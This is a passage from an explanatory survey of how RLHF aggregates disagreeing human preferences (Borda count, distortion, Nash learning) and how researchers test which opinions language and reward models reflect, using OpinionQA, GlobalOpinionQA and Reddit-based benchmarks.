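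Half the population can lose out too, not just an intense minority. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered the possible answers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued answers below 0.8 at their number. Above 0.8, half the people valued an answer at twice its number and half valued it at zero, so the average utility kept rising with the number. But the Borda count fell from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, where opinion split, and the fitted scores closely followed the Borda count.

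Even when people disagree, the scores rank answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. That might be roughly true of tastes in phrasing, but it is unlikely for stances on a contested question. A person who dislikes one argument against compulsory voting tends to dislike the others too, and some stances divide people far more than others.

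There is also a case for ignoring how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. A developer who agrees might be content with Borda count, but should not say its scores measure how much good an answer does.

### Why raters can gain by misreporting

Voting theorists have long known that people can sometimes get a better result under Borda count by lying about their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have the same incentive. In the example with three answers, the 60 supporters of compulsory voting want A to win, but B leads by 1.4 to 1.2 because everyone prefers it to the weak argument C. The supporters already choose A every time, so they can't raise its total, but they can lower B's by claiming to prefer C to B.

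If 21 out of every 100 judgments of B against C are false in this way, B's total falls to 1.19 and C's rises to 0.61, so A wins with 1.2. The supporters don't have to misstate their view of compulsory voting, and a developer who looked only at comparisons between A and B would find nothing wrong. The opponents can't effectively counter this with false judgments of their own, because they already rank B first and A last. The false judgments also train the reward model to overrate a bad argument, which could affect its scores on other prompts.

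To do this deliberately, raters need to know roughly what others think and which answers have a chance of winning. A contractor who sees a few pairs a minute probably doesn't know this, and a screening test for agreement might catch anyone who often prefers bad answers. Users who give feedback through buttons in a chat product aren't screened this way, and an organised group of them could agree on a strategy.

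### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a training method can lose. It compares the trained model with the best model a developer could provide if they knew exactly how much everyone valued each answer, and divides the best model's average utility by the trained model's. With the indifferent supporters and passionate opponents of compulsory voting, always giving answer A instead of B makes this ratio 0.94/0.6, or about 1.57. A method's distortion is the largest ratio it can produce in any population, given unlimited comparisons. Because this is the worst case, typical losses may be much smaller.

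Gölz and colleagues don't assume that people always pick the answer they value more. Each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses A over B with probability

σ(η × (utility of A − utility of B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to one person at a time instead of the whole group. The number η measures how reliably people choose what they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, the letter that stands for the KL price elsewhere in this account.)

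Noise in the raters' choices helps B, the better answer on average, get the higher score. With η at 5, the supporters who barely prefer A choose it only 62% of the time, while the opponents choose B more than 99% of the time, so A wins just 38% of all comparisons. A scores higher only when η exceeds about 16. How consistently people choose therefore reflects how much they care, and a developer who asked each rater several times but recorded only their usual choice would lose some of that information.

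It is also easy to manipulate. If the supporters realised what was happening, they could pick A every time, as though they cared deeply, and A would again win 60% of comparisons.

Even honest choices reveal strength of feeling only imperfectly, because the logistic curve flattens. Once someone almost always chooses B, caring twice as much hardly changes their choices. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person judges one pair, no method whatsoever can guarantee a distortion below

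(η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η)

For large η, this is close to η/2. The table gives some values.

| η | Chance of choosing the better answer when utilities differ by 0.1 | The same when they differ by 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 73% | Over 99.9% | 5.00 |
| 20 | 88% | Over 99.9% | 10.00 |

At η = 10, then, a developer can be sure of achieving only a fifth of the best possible average utility. Developers can't estimate η from a dataset with one judgment per rater, because noise and disagreement look the same there. Asking raters to judge the same items again, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for detecting non-attitudes, would help estimate it.

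Asking each person for slightly more information could also lower the limit. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify which types of people are in the population and what each type values. The time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel, and so may the strength ratings that many developers discard.

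Without a KL penalty, a language model trained with RLHF would always give the highest-scoring answer, the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion is then at least about η, which is twice the best achievable, and at most a multiple of η². When the model has to stay within a fixed KL divergence of its starting version, the distortion can grow exponentially with η. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, it can exceed any bound that depends only on η. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

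The KL limit adds a difficulty because it makes the sizes of the gaps between scores matter. Without the limit, the optimal model depends only on which answer scores highest, but under the limit it also depends on how much each change raises the score relative to how far it moves the model from its starting point. The Borda theorem guarantees only the order of the scores.

### Nash learning from human feedback

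Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, does reach the lowest possible distortion, and it does so without scores. Developers train a model to look at two answers together and predict how likely people are to prefer one to the other. They then set up a game in which two language models answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the opponent's. They look for a model that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. Because the game is symmetric, such a model wins at least half the time against any opponent. In practice, developers approximate such a model by training one against versions of itself.

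With the three answers about compulsory voting, this method gives A every time, because A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. It mixes answers only when no single one beats all the others, which can happen when majorities form a cycle. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. The best strategy is then to give each answer a third of the time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that without such cycles, some answer must beat every other one.

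Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a compact version of the proof that Nash learning reaches the limit. Take a person who values the Nash model's answer at u and the best possible model's answer at v. The person's probability of choosing the Nash answer, minus their probability of choosing the other, is never more than

2η × (u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η

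The quarter is the slope of the logistic curve at its steepest point, and ℓ is its average slope between utility gaps of 0 and 1. Averaged over everyone, the left side is at least zero because the Nash model wins at least half of the comparisons, so the right side must be too. The Nash model's average utility is therefore at least 4ℓ times the best possible, and 1/(4ℓ) is the limit in the table. At η = 5, 4ℓ is about 0.39.

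The same guarantee holds with a KL limit, provided the limit applies to both players and to the best possible model. This gives Nash learning a large advantage over RLHF in the worst case, but not in every case. If people value their first, second and last choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, and always choose what they prefer, Nash learning picks A and gives them 0.6 on average, while Borda count picks B and gives them 0.7. When there are only two answers and no KL limit, Nash learning and RLHF make the same choice, so Nash learning would also let the indifferent supporters of compulsory voting outvote the passionate opponents. The resulting model would argue for compulsory voting every time, so it would be no closer to the population's 60–40 split than a model trained with RLHF.

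### The defence of RLHF

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, argue that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner", meaning it raises average utility reasonably well. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both this paper and the original critique. The new analysis traces the exponential losses to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the starting model tends to give. It also assumes reward clipping, which caps how extreme the scores can be.

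*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* measures the mismatch with B, a bound on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequency in the comparisons to its frequency in the starting model's output. In a regime the paper presents as representative, distortion grows roughly in proportion to η × B. If the two sources match, distortion is at most a constant multiple of η, the same order as the best possible. According to the paper's plain-language summary, a mismatch always causes some loss, but the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

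The weak argument C shows why a mismatch matters. If C makes up a third of the comparisons, B gets the highest score. If the starting model would give C only 1% of the time, then B leads because it beats an answer that users would rarely see. Collecting comparisons between the starting model's own answers would give A the highest score again.

How far this defence applies depends on where a developer's comparisons come from. A developer that collects fresh judgments of its own model's answers comes close to the required match, but one that reuses a public dataset such as PRISM does not, because those answers come from many different models. The remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed for missing viewpoints also makes a match harder to achieve, since deliberately diverse answers are less like a model's ordinary output.

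A second defence judges RLHF by the rules of voting theory instead of by average utility. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note that RLHF performs well in practice even though it violates almost all the basic requirements for a voting rule, including the one that a Condorcet winner should win. But they argue that it does meet some of them under mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the key assumption is that a single person judges each comparison. RLHF then chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one, and it reproduces the majority's ranking when the majority verdicts on all the pairs fit into a single ranking.

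Preference datasets often have only one judgment per pair, as with InstructGPT. The majority view recorded for such a pair is one rater's choice, which may differ from the population's. If a different random rater judges each of the three pairs in the compulsory voting example, A comes first in only 36% of datasets, although it is the population's Condorcet winner. B comes first in 40%, and in the remaining 24% the judgments form a cycle and all three answers tie. When A or B comes first, RLHF would be faithful to the recorded judgments, but often not to the opinions of the people those judgments were meant to represent.

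The critics and defenders therefore agree on the mathematics but assume different conditions. Gölz and colleagues allow any source of comparisons and any population, while Oko and colleagues restrict the source and the scores. Xiao and colleagues restrict how many people judge each pair and do not consider average utility. None of these results guarantees a good outcome for any particular group, because the average can be high even when a minority gets very little.

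Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to measure how much that can matter. They simulated one comparison per person for training and calculated utility from held-out ratings. With Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, meaning it got about 78% of the average utility it would have got from its best fixed mix of coffees. A method that accounted for group membership reduced the worst-served group's distortion to 1.08. Both figures are far below the worst cases in the theory, but people's tastes in coffee may well be less opposed than their views on compulsory voting.

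## How stance-matching tests work and how far they can be trusted

Voting theory predicts how a training method treats disagreement, but not which opinions a particular model favours. To find that out, researchers usually give the model questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with people's. The best-known test is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Many later tests reuse its questions or its way of reading a model's answers.

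### How OpinionQA reads a model's opinions

Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The polls ran between 2017 and 2021 and covered subjects such as guns, privacy, race and trust in science. Pew also records respondents' attributes, such as age, income, religion and political party. The team used 12 of these attributes to define 60 overlapping groups in the United States and work out how each group had answered.

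Pew surveys thousands of people to get an opinion distribution, but researchers can get one from a language model with a single question, because the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The prompt labels the possible answers A, B, C and so on. Researchers take the probability of each letter, ignore all other continuations, and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 100%. If a model gives A 30%, B 15%, C 5% and all other continuations 50%, its opinion distribution is 60% A, 30% B and 10% C.

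The rescaling hides how likely the model was to pick an option at all. Santurkar and colleagues found that, across their nine models, the letters generally received at least 30% of the probability on average, so other text could still receive most of it. They also left out the answer "Refused", which many Pew questions offer, and compared refusal rates separately, because a refusal has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

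### From distributions to a score

A model's score for a group is

score = average over questions of [1 − W/(N − 1)]

where N is the number of possible answers and W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's opinion distribution and the group's. This is the least movement that turns one distribution into the other, if moving all of the probability by one answer counts as 1. The largest possible distance is N − 1, which occurs when everyone in the group gives the answer at one end of the scale and the model always gives the answer at the other. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1.

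The distance depends on the order of the answers. Suppose everyone in a group trusts scientists "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. Under measures that ignore order, such as the KL divergence, the two models would be equally wrong, because neither ever gives the group's answer.

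Real groups are less united. Suppose 40% of people answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". To match a model that always answers "a fair amount", the 40% would have to move one step, the 20% one step and the 10% two steps. The distance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the score is 1 − 0.8/3, or about 0.73. The table gives the scores of some other models on the same question.

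| Model's answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all" | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40/30/20/10, the same as people's | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Always "a fair amount" | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 10/20/30/40, the reverse of people's | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always "a great deal" | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always "not at all" | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The model with the reversed split mostly expresses distrust, yet it scores 0.67, the same as a model that always gives people's most popular answer. No model can score below 0.33 on this question, because people's answers are too spread out for any distribution to be far from all of them. A model that spreads its probability evenly, as it might if the question were blank, scores higher than every model in the table except the perfect match.

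A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that a model agrees with a group 80% of the time, or even that the two lean the same way. When Santurkar and colleagues tested models without mentioning any group, every group's score fell between about 0.66 and 0.84. For comparison, the team also scored groups of people against each other. All 60 groups resembled the general public more closely than any model did. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

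Comparing one model's scores for two groups is more informative because both scores come from the same questions, so whatever raises scores in general largely cancels out. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) applied the same formula to OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 and found scores of 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans. On a four-option question, the difference of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about 14% of the model's answers one step closer to the Democrats' answers.

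Some studies compare only each group's most common answer, which can exaggerate the differences between groups, as *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) warns. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, their majority answers are opposite, even though their full distributions of answers score 0.90 for similarity.

### Default stances and stances on request

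The scores so far describe default stances, the ones a model expresses when the prompt doesn't specify whose view to give. Santurkar and colleagues also measured how well a model adopts a group's stances on request. They indicated the group with an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. They tested 22 groups on 500 questions that often divide those groups.

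Most models' answers moved closer to those of the group in the prompt, but they still matched some groups better than others. For each question, the researchers kept whichever of the three prompts came closest to the group's real answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from picking the best of three attempts, since even among three random variations on a model's default answer, one would usually be closer.

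A model's results in the two settings can differ. A model that argues for compulsory voting whenever a user raises the subject might still predict accurately how opponents would answer a survey about it. Its default stance affects every user who doesn't specify a point of view, while its ability to portray opponents matters mainly to people who ask it to do so. Neither result shows whether the model would agree with an opponent who was talking to it.

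Santurkar and colleagues described OpinionQA as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model that perfectly matched a group's opinions would also match any racist views its members held, and no model's default answers on abortion can match both Democrats and Republicans. A model that adopts opinions on request avoids that conflict but could trap people in echo chambers.

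Researchers have since used the questions as a benchmark anyway. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) calls OpinionQA a popular dataset for research on simulating people and representing diverse preferences, and *SimBench* (2025) includes 736 of its questions in a test of how well models simulate human groups. This seems fair for predicting a group's answers, because a prediction can be right or wrong. The warning applies more strongly to a model's default stances, where a higher score for one group often means a lower score for another.

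### Comparing models with countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. Durmus, one of its co-authors, then led a team at Anthropic that built a global counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA, described in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). It has 2,556 questions, most of them from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The team compares a model's answers with the average answers in each country.

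The team tested one Anthropic model, trained with RLHF and constitutional AI. By default, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still differ greatly from the answers people in those countries gave. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

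Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers towards that country's, sometimes too far. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable and 42% said it was acceptable. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%, and explained its choice with generalisations about Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have the same effect. Even when asked in Russian, the model gave answers that stayed closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian opinion.

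GlobalOpinionQA also changed the score, to 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the shares of each answer and ignores the order of the answers. This can reverse a ranking, as it does in the question about scientists. On OpinionQA's measure, the model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.73 and the reversed model 0.67. On GlobalOpinionQA's measure, using base-2 logarithms so that the distance runs from 0 to 1, the reversed model scores higher, by 0.61 to 0.30. The new measure penalises false certainty heavily and doesn't take into account that the reversed model's answers are at the wrong end of the scale.

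The choice of distance may matter less in practice than this suggests. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared methods of predicting national opinion, using 2,088 of the questions and data from 131 countries. They scored each method with the Jensen–Shannon distance, a distance that accounts for the order of the answers, and a mixture that accounts for order only when the answers have one. They reached the same conclusions with all three. But every method was meant to reproduce a spread of opinion, so we can't infer that the distances would also agree on a model that nearly always gives one answer.

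### Comparing models with online communities

Surveys are expensive, and demographic groups like "women" or "people over 65" include people with very different outlooks. Two newer tests instead use Reddit, whose users gather in thousands of communities called subreddits. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) built *STEER-BENCH* from 30 pairs of opposed communities, such as one for parents and one for people who don't want children. They used GPT-4o to turn the communities' comments into about 5,500 multiple-choice questions and pick the answer each community would give.

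Chen and colleagues tested 13 models with prompts that gave no information about the community, gave only its name, or included sample answers in its style. Most models did best when they saw 12 sample answers on the same topic, though two Claude models did better with just the name. Overall accuracy reached about 65% at best. Models did well on diet and religion and worse on music and technology, perhaps because tastes in music are harder to infer than positions in an argument. On abortion, accuracy ranged from 28% for a small Llama model to 81% for a larger Qwen model.

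The paper compares the best models' 65% with 81% for human experts, but the figures may not be comparable. The 81% seems to come from a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, which measures how much the combined judgments of four volunteers agreed with GPT-4o's answers, after allowing for chance. If two answers were equally likely, that kappa would mean agreement on about 91% of questions. The volunteers also chose between only two answers, and the researchers dropped their judgments of communities they didn't know.

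Another problem, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that GPT-4o's role gives an advantage to models that interpret Reddit comments as it does, whether or not the community's members would accept that interpretation. The test also allows only one correct answer per community, so a model gets no credit for representing disagreement within the community.

*CommunityBench*, by Lin and Wei (2026), does measure disagreement. It covers 6,919 communities and uses real comments as the possible answers, usually four per question. Each model receives a description of the community and performs four tasks:

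- choosing the comment that the community liked best
- predicting how the community's approval divides among the comments
- writing a reply in the community's style, which three other AI models judge
- identifying which community produced a given pattern of approval

Lin and Wei tested 17 models. DeepSeek-V3 was the best at choosing the favourite comment and was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Models did worse on communities with fewer subscribers. Identifying a community from its votes was easier, and GPT-4o got 84% of those questions right.

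A good score for predicting how approval divides can mislead. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, had the smallest average distance from the communities' real distributions. But it identified the most popular comment less than 10% of the time, and its ranking of the comments barely correlated with the real one. A model that gave every comment about the same share would produce this pattern if ties counted as errors. Approval in these communities is spread fairly evenly, so equal shares are never far off.

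The approval figures are estimates. Reddit publishes a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, so a score of 5 could mean 10 up and 5 down or 100 up and 95 down. Lin and Wei inferred the two totals from this score and the share of upvotes for the whole post. People also upvote comments for being funny or for being near the top of the page, so a popular comment may not express a popular opinion.

| Test | Whose opinions | How researchers know them | Default stances | Stances on request |
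|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 60 US groups | Pew polls | Yes | Yes |
| GlobalOpinionQA | People in many countries | Pew and World Values Survey polls | Yes | Yes |
| STEER-BENCH | 30 pairs of opposed subreddits | GPT-4o's interpretation of comments | As a baseline | Yes |
| CommunityBench | 6,919 subreddits | Estimated upvotes | No | Yes |

### When the letter matters more than the answer

All of these tests assume that a model's choice depends on what the answers mean. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) checked this in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a census survey that asks for facts such as sex, income and health insurance. They then changed which letter went with each answer.

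Every model showed a substantial bias towards the answer labelled A, and the smaller ones often chose it almost regardless of the question. Swapping the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over the different orders, models without post-training gave every answer nearly the same probability. The answers of models with post-training varied more but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but it was nearer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

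Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied the published scores to the OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA surveys. In most cases, models best matched the groups whose own answers were most evenly spread. The pattern is therefore not limited to questions about sex or health insurance, where an even split might be a sensible response because a model has neither.

The formula explains why. A model that always divides its probability equally among four answers scores 0.83 for a group that splits 40/30/20/10, but only 0.63 for one that splits 70/20/10/0. It seems to represent the first group better, even though it favours no answer. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, this could account for part of what OpinionQA found. Models without post-training had best matched people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, whose answers are the most evenly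 spread compared with other groups in the same category, such as income or religion. The models matched people over 65 and widowed people badly, and these groups have the least evenly spread answers in their categories.

Comparisons between groups are therefore safest when the groups are about as divided as each other. Groups that split 10/20/30/40 and 40/30/20/10 would both score 0.83 with the even model, so if another model scored higher for one than for the other, its answers would really lean toward that group. For other groups, researchers could calculate the score an even split would get and report how far above or below it the model scores.

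Santurkar and colleagues had already tried shuffling the answers and concluded that the overall trends held. Their detailed results only partly support this. Three of the nine models switched from being closer to Democrats to being closer to Republicans, though their gaps were all below 0.02. In OpenAI's three largest feedback-trained models, the lean towards Democrats grew. Across all nine models, shuffling changed the gap between the parties by up to 0.03. GPT-4.1's gap of 0.047 is larger, so answer order is less likely to explain it, although it might still partly reflect how evenly each party's supporters are divided.

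Shuffling has a drawback for questions with ordered answers, since a scale that runs from "not much" to "a great deal" to "not at all" would confuse people too. Pew therefore keeps such scales in order. Reversing the whole scale keeps neighboring answers together, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) did this with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. On a scale from 0 to 1, reversal moved the average answer by about 0.20. A shift that large could easily hide a difference of 0.047 between parties. The study suggests that the model's small size may be one cause, and it reduced the bias by using each direction half the time.

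### Forced choices and free text

Users rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether results from such questions carry over to other situations. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts designed to make the model choose an answer.

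Röttger and colleagues first removed this pressure. Four of the ten models they tested then gave no valid answers, and a fifth gave only one, so forcing these models to choose produces answers they would rarely give otherwise. The most compliant model chose an option for only 76% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 said that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments on both sides.

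The wording of the question also mattered. The team asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model for their opinion in ten slightly different ways, for example by replacing "view" with "thoughts". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. The rewording shifted the overall results by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the questionnaire's website. But every version placed both models in the same quarter of the map, economically left-wing and socially libertarian, so the general direction was more stable than the exact position.

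The researchers then asked the same two models to write about each proposition, for instance in a blog post. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the models mostly agreed when choosing from a list but mostly disagreed when writing freely, and no propositions changed in the opposite direction. This suggests that the format itself affects the answers, making the models either more likely to agree when picking an option or more likely to disagree when writing an essay. In a sample of 200 of the written answers, 79% disagreed with the proposition. Free text is closer to ordinary use, but it isn't a neutral measure of a model's opinions. The prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, which most users wouldn't do.

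*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed choices as a consistent and practical basis for comparing many models, and cites work by David Rozado that found political leanings in the same direction across several questionnaires. This reasonably supports using the tests to compare models, or two versions of one model, under identical conditions. It is weaker support for claims about what users will read, because a model could show a lean on every questionnaire but not in its essays. Santurkar and colleagues also left open whether their results would carry over to conversation.

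Critics of these tests also have to allow for inconsistency in people. Pew's respondents react to the order of answers, and raters sometimes score the same text differently. Röttger and colleagues argue that the instability they found is much greater than in people, but they did not test their paraphrases on people. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) collected data from both people and models. It repeated an experiment about affordable housing and varied whether participants answered about a nearby site or a distant one first. The order clearly changed the results for four open models, by between 0.10 and 0.37 on the study's measure, while the change for people was 0.04 and could have been chance. The study did not directly compare the sizes of these effects, so it does not conclude that the models were more sensitive than people.

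Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on tasks that resemble their real use, repeating each test with different wording, and limiting claims to the situation tested. A researcher following this advice might report that a model usually argues for compulsory voting when asked for a newspaper column, but not that the model supports compulsory voting. Some claims could be broader, because on certain propositions the models gave the same answer however the team asked.

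### Matching every question but not the people

A model could get a stable, perfect score on every question and still combine opinions in ways that people don't. Suppose 60% of people favour compulsory voting and the same 60% favour lowering the voting age, while the other 40% oppose both. A model that answers each question independently, favouring each proposal 60% of the time, would score 1.00. But if we drew many pairs of answers from it, about 48% would favour one proposal and oppose the other, which nobody in this population does.

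Libovický (2026) examined this problem in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, using the World Values Survey in three languages and five countries. The study found that high average agreement with people does not guarantee that a model's answers relate to one another as people's do. Two common scores, mean squared distance and KL divergence, were only weakly correlated, so the choice between them could affect which model looks most representative.

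Results also changed significantly when models reasoned before answering, and when Libovický drew answers at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Many recent models reason before they answer, so the probability of the first letter, which OpinionQA uses, may not predict their final answer well. Libovický recommends letting models reason, drawing dozens of answers to each question, and using several scores, including one that compares how answers to different questions are related.

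## Which opinions existing reward models favour

Researchers can also test a reward model directly on survey questions. This avoids some problems with testing language models, which can refuse to answer or go off topic. A reward model scores any answer it is given, so researchers can compare all the possible answers to a question, including ones a language model would hardly ever write.

### Scoring every answer

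Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, audited seven open reward models with 493 questions from OpinionQA. For each question, the reward model scored every possible answer. Elle then turned the scores into shares:

share of answer y = exp(r(y)) / [sum of exp(r) over all the answers]

If a reward model scores "yes" at 1 and "no" at 0, those scores convert to shares of 73% and 27%. Elle treated these shares as the model's opinion distribution and used the OpinionQA formula to compare them with the answers of 60 American groups. The study also used PRISM, but with the Jensen–Shannon distance, because PRISM's answers have no natural order.

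How well a reward model matched people's opinions depended mostly on the model and much less on which group of people it was compared with. On PRISM, the match with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 for a model called Beaver to 0.930 for one built on Pythia, a family of small open language models.

Elle also ranked the groups from best to worst matched for each reward model. On OpinionQA the rankings largely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models (1 would mean identical rankings). The best-matched groups included people in the American South, people with less formal education and people with family incomes below $30,000. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched.

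Agreement was strongest for groups defined by income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and much weaker for ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05). Citizenship has only two groups, so any two reward models agree completely or disagree completely. An average of 0.05 over the 21 pairs of models means five of the seven matched one group better and two matched the other. On PRISM the rankings agreed less, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the attribute.

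Elle then tried to move the reward models towards particular groups by adding text to the question, using the same three kinds of text that Santurkar and colleagues had used with language models. None of them reliably improved the match. The effects were small, between 0.06 and 0.15 on a scale up to 1, and in most cases the match was better without the added text. One likely reason is that a reward model trained without information about the raters has little chance to learn that a description of a person should change which answer is better.

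### Why the scores are not shares of opinion

Elle's formula for converting scores to shares works in the simplest case. When raters split 60–40 between two answers, it converts the fitted score gap of 0.41 back into 60% and 40%.

Even with only three answers, percentages calculated from reward scores can differ from survey results. In the earlier example, A is for compulsory voting, B is a good case against it and C is a weak case against it. If a survey asked people for their favourite, 60% would choose A, 40% would choose B and nobody would choose C. But the fitted scores of 0, 0.31 and −1.24 convert to 38%, 51% and 11%. The percentages differ because the scores depend on how often each answer beats the others, while the survey counts only first choices.

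Scores from real reward models are hard to compare because their size depends on the training method and has no common unit, as Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) point out in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. They changed the gender of a pronoun in sentences about various occupations and measured how far the scores moved. The average difference per occupation was about 27 points for the reward model Eurus and 0.002 for ArmoRM. They attribute this gap to scale rather than to a vast difference in bias.

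Scale has a large effect on the shares. People split 40/30/20/10 on the earlier question about trust in scientists. Suppose a reward model scores the answers in that same order, with equal gaps between neighbouring answers. The table shows how the shares change when only the size of the gap varies.

| Gap between neighbouring answers | Shares, from "a great deal" to "not at all" | Match with people |
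|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29/26/24/21 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 41/28/19/12 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 64/24/9/3 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 100/0/0/0 | 0.67 |

All four versions rank the answers identically, and a developer could make them equivalent in training by adjusting β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But the match ranges from 0.67 to 0.98, a wider range than Elle found on PRISM, so differences in scale could explain some or all of Elle's finding.

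Elle accepts that the absolute match depends on the reward model and puts more weight on the ranking of groups, but scale can affect the ranking too. A reward model with small gaps has nearly equal shares, so it will tend to match the groups with the most evenly spread answers, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with language models. People with low incomes are one such group, and they were among the groups that Elle's reward models matched best. People with extreme political views, who probably agree with each other more, came near the bottom. Some of the agreement between reward models may therefore come from their fairly even shares rather than from favouring the same opinions. Measuring how well an even split matches each group would help to check this.

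The layout of the question may also matter. Elle tested many layouts on one survey question, found no significant change in the ranking of the answers, and used a single layout for everything else. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found more sensitivity in a different task. When they added a short instruction to continue the text, five leading reward models changed 13% to 23% of their choices between a stereotyped sentence and one that contradicts the stereotype.

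A safer approach is to check only which of two answers scores higher, since that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Several of the audits below do this.

### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Christian and colleagues tested whether a reward model keeps some of the values of its base model, the language model it starts from. They used ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. They gave each one 54 slightly different prompts asking for one word naming the best or the worst thing ever, and looked at how it ranked a list of possible words. Psychologists had already classified some of the words as expressing agency, which concerns a person's own goals ("freedom", "success"), and others as expressing communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family").

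When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standards. On average, the ten top-scoring words of each Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of each Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. So the Llama-based models also scored communion words highly, and differed mainly in scoring agency words highly too.

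Differences between raters can't explain all of this. In earlier work, Christian and others compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The top answers were variations of "Love" for the Gemma-based model and of "Freedom" for the Llama-based one. The underlying language models show the same tendency even before post-training. When the team treated the difference between a Llama and a Gemma model as an implicit reward for turning Gemma into Llama, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs they tried. The gap generally grew with model size.

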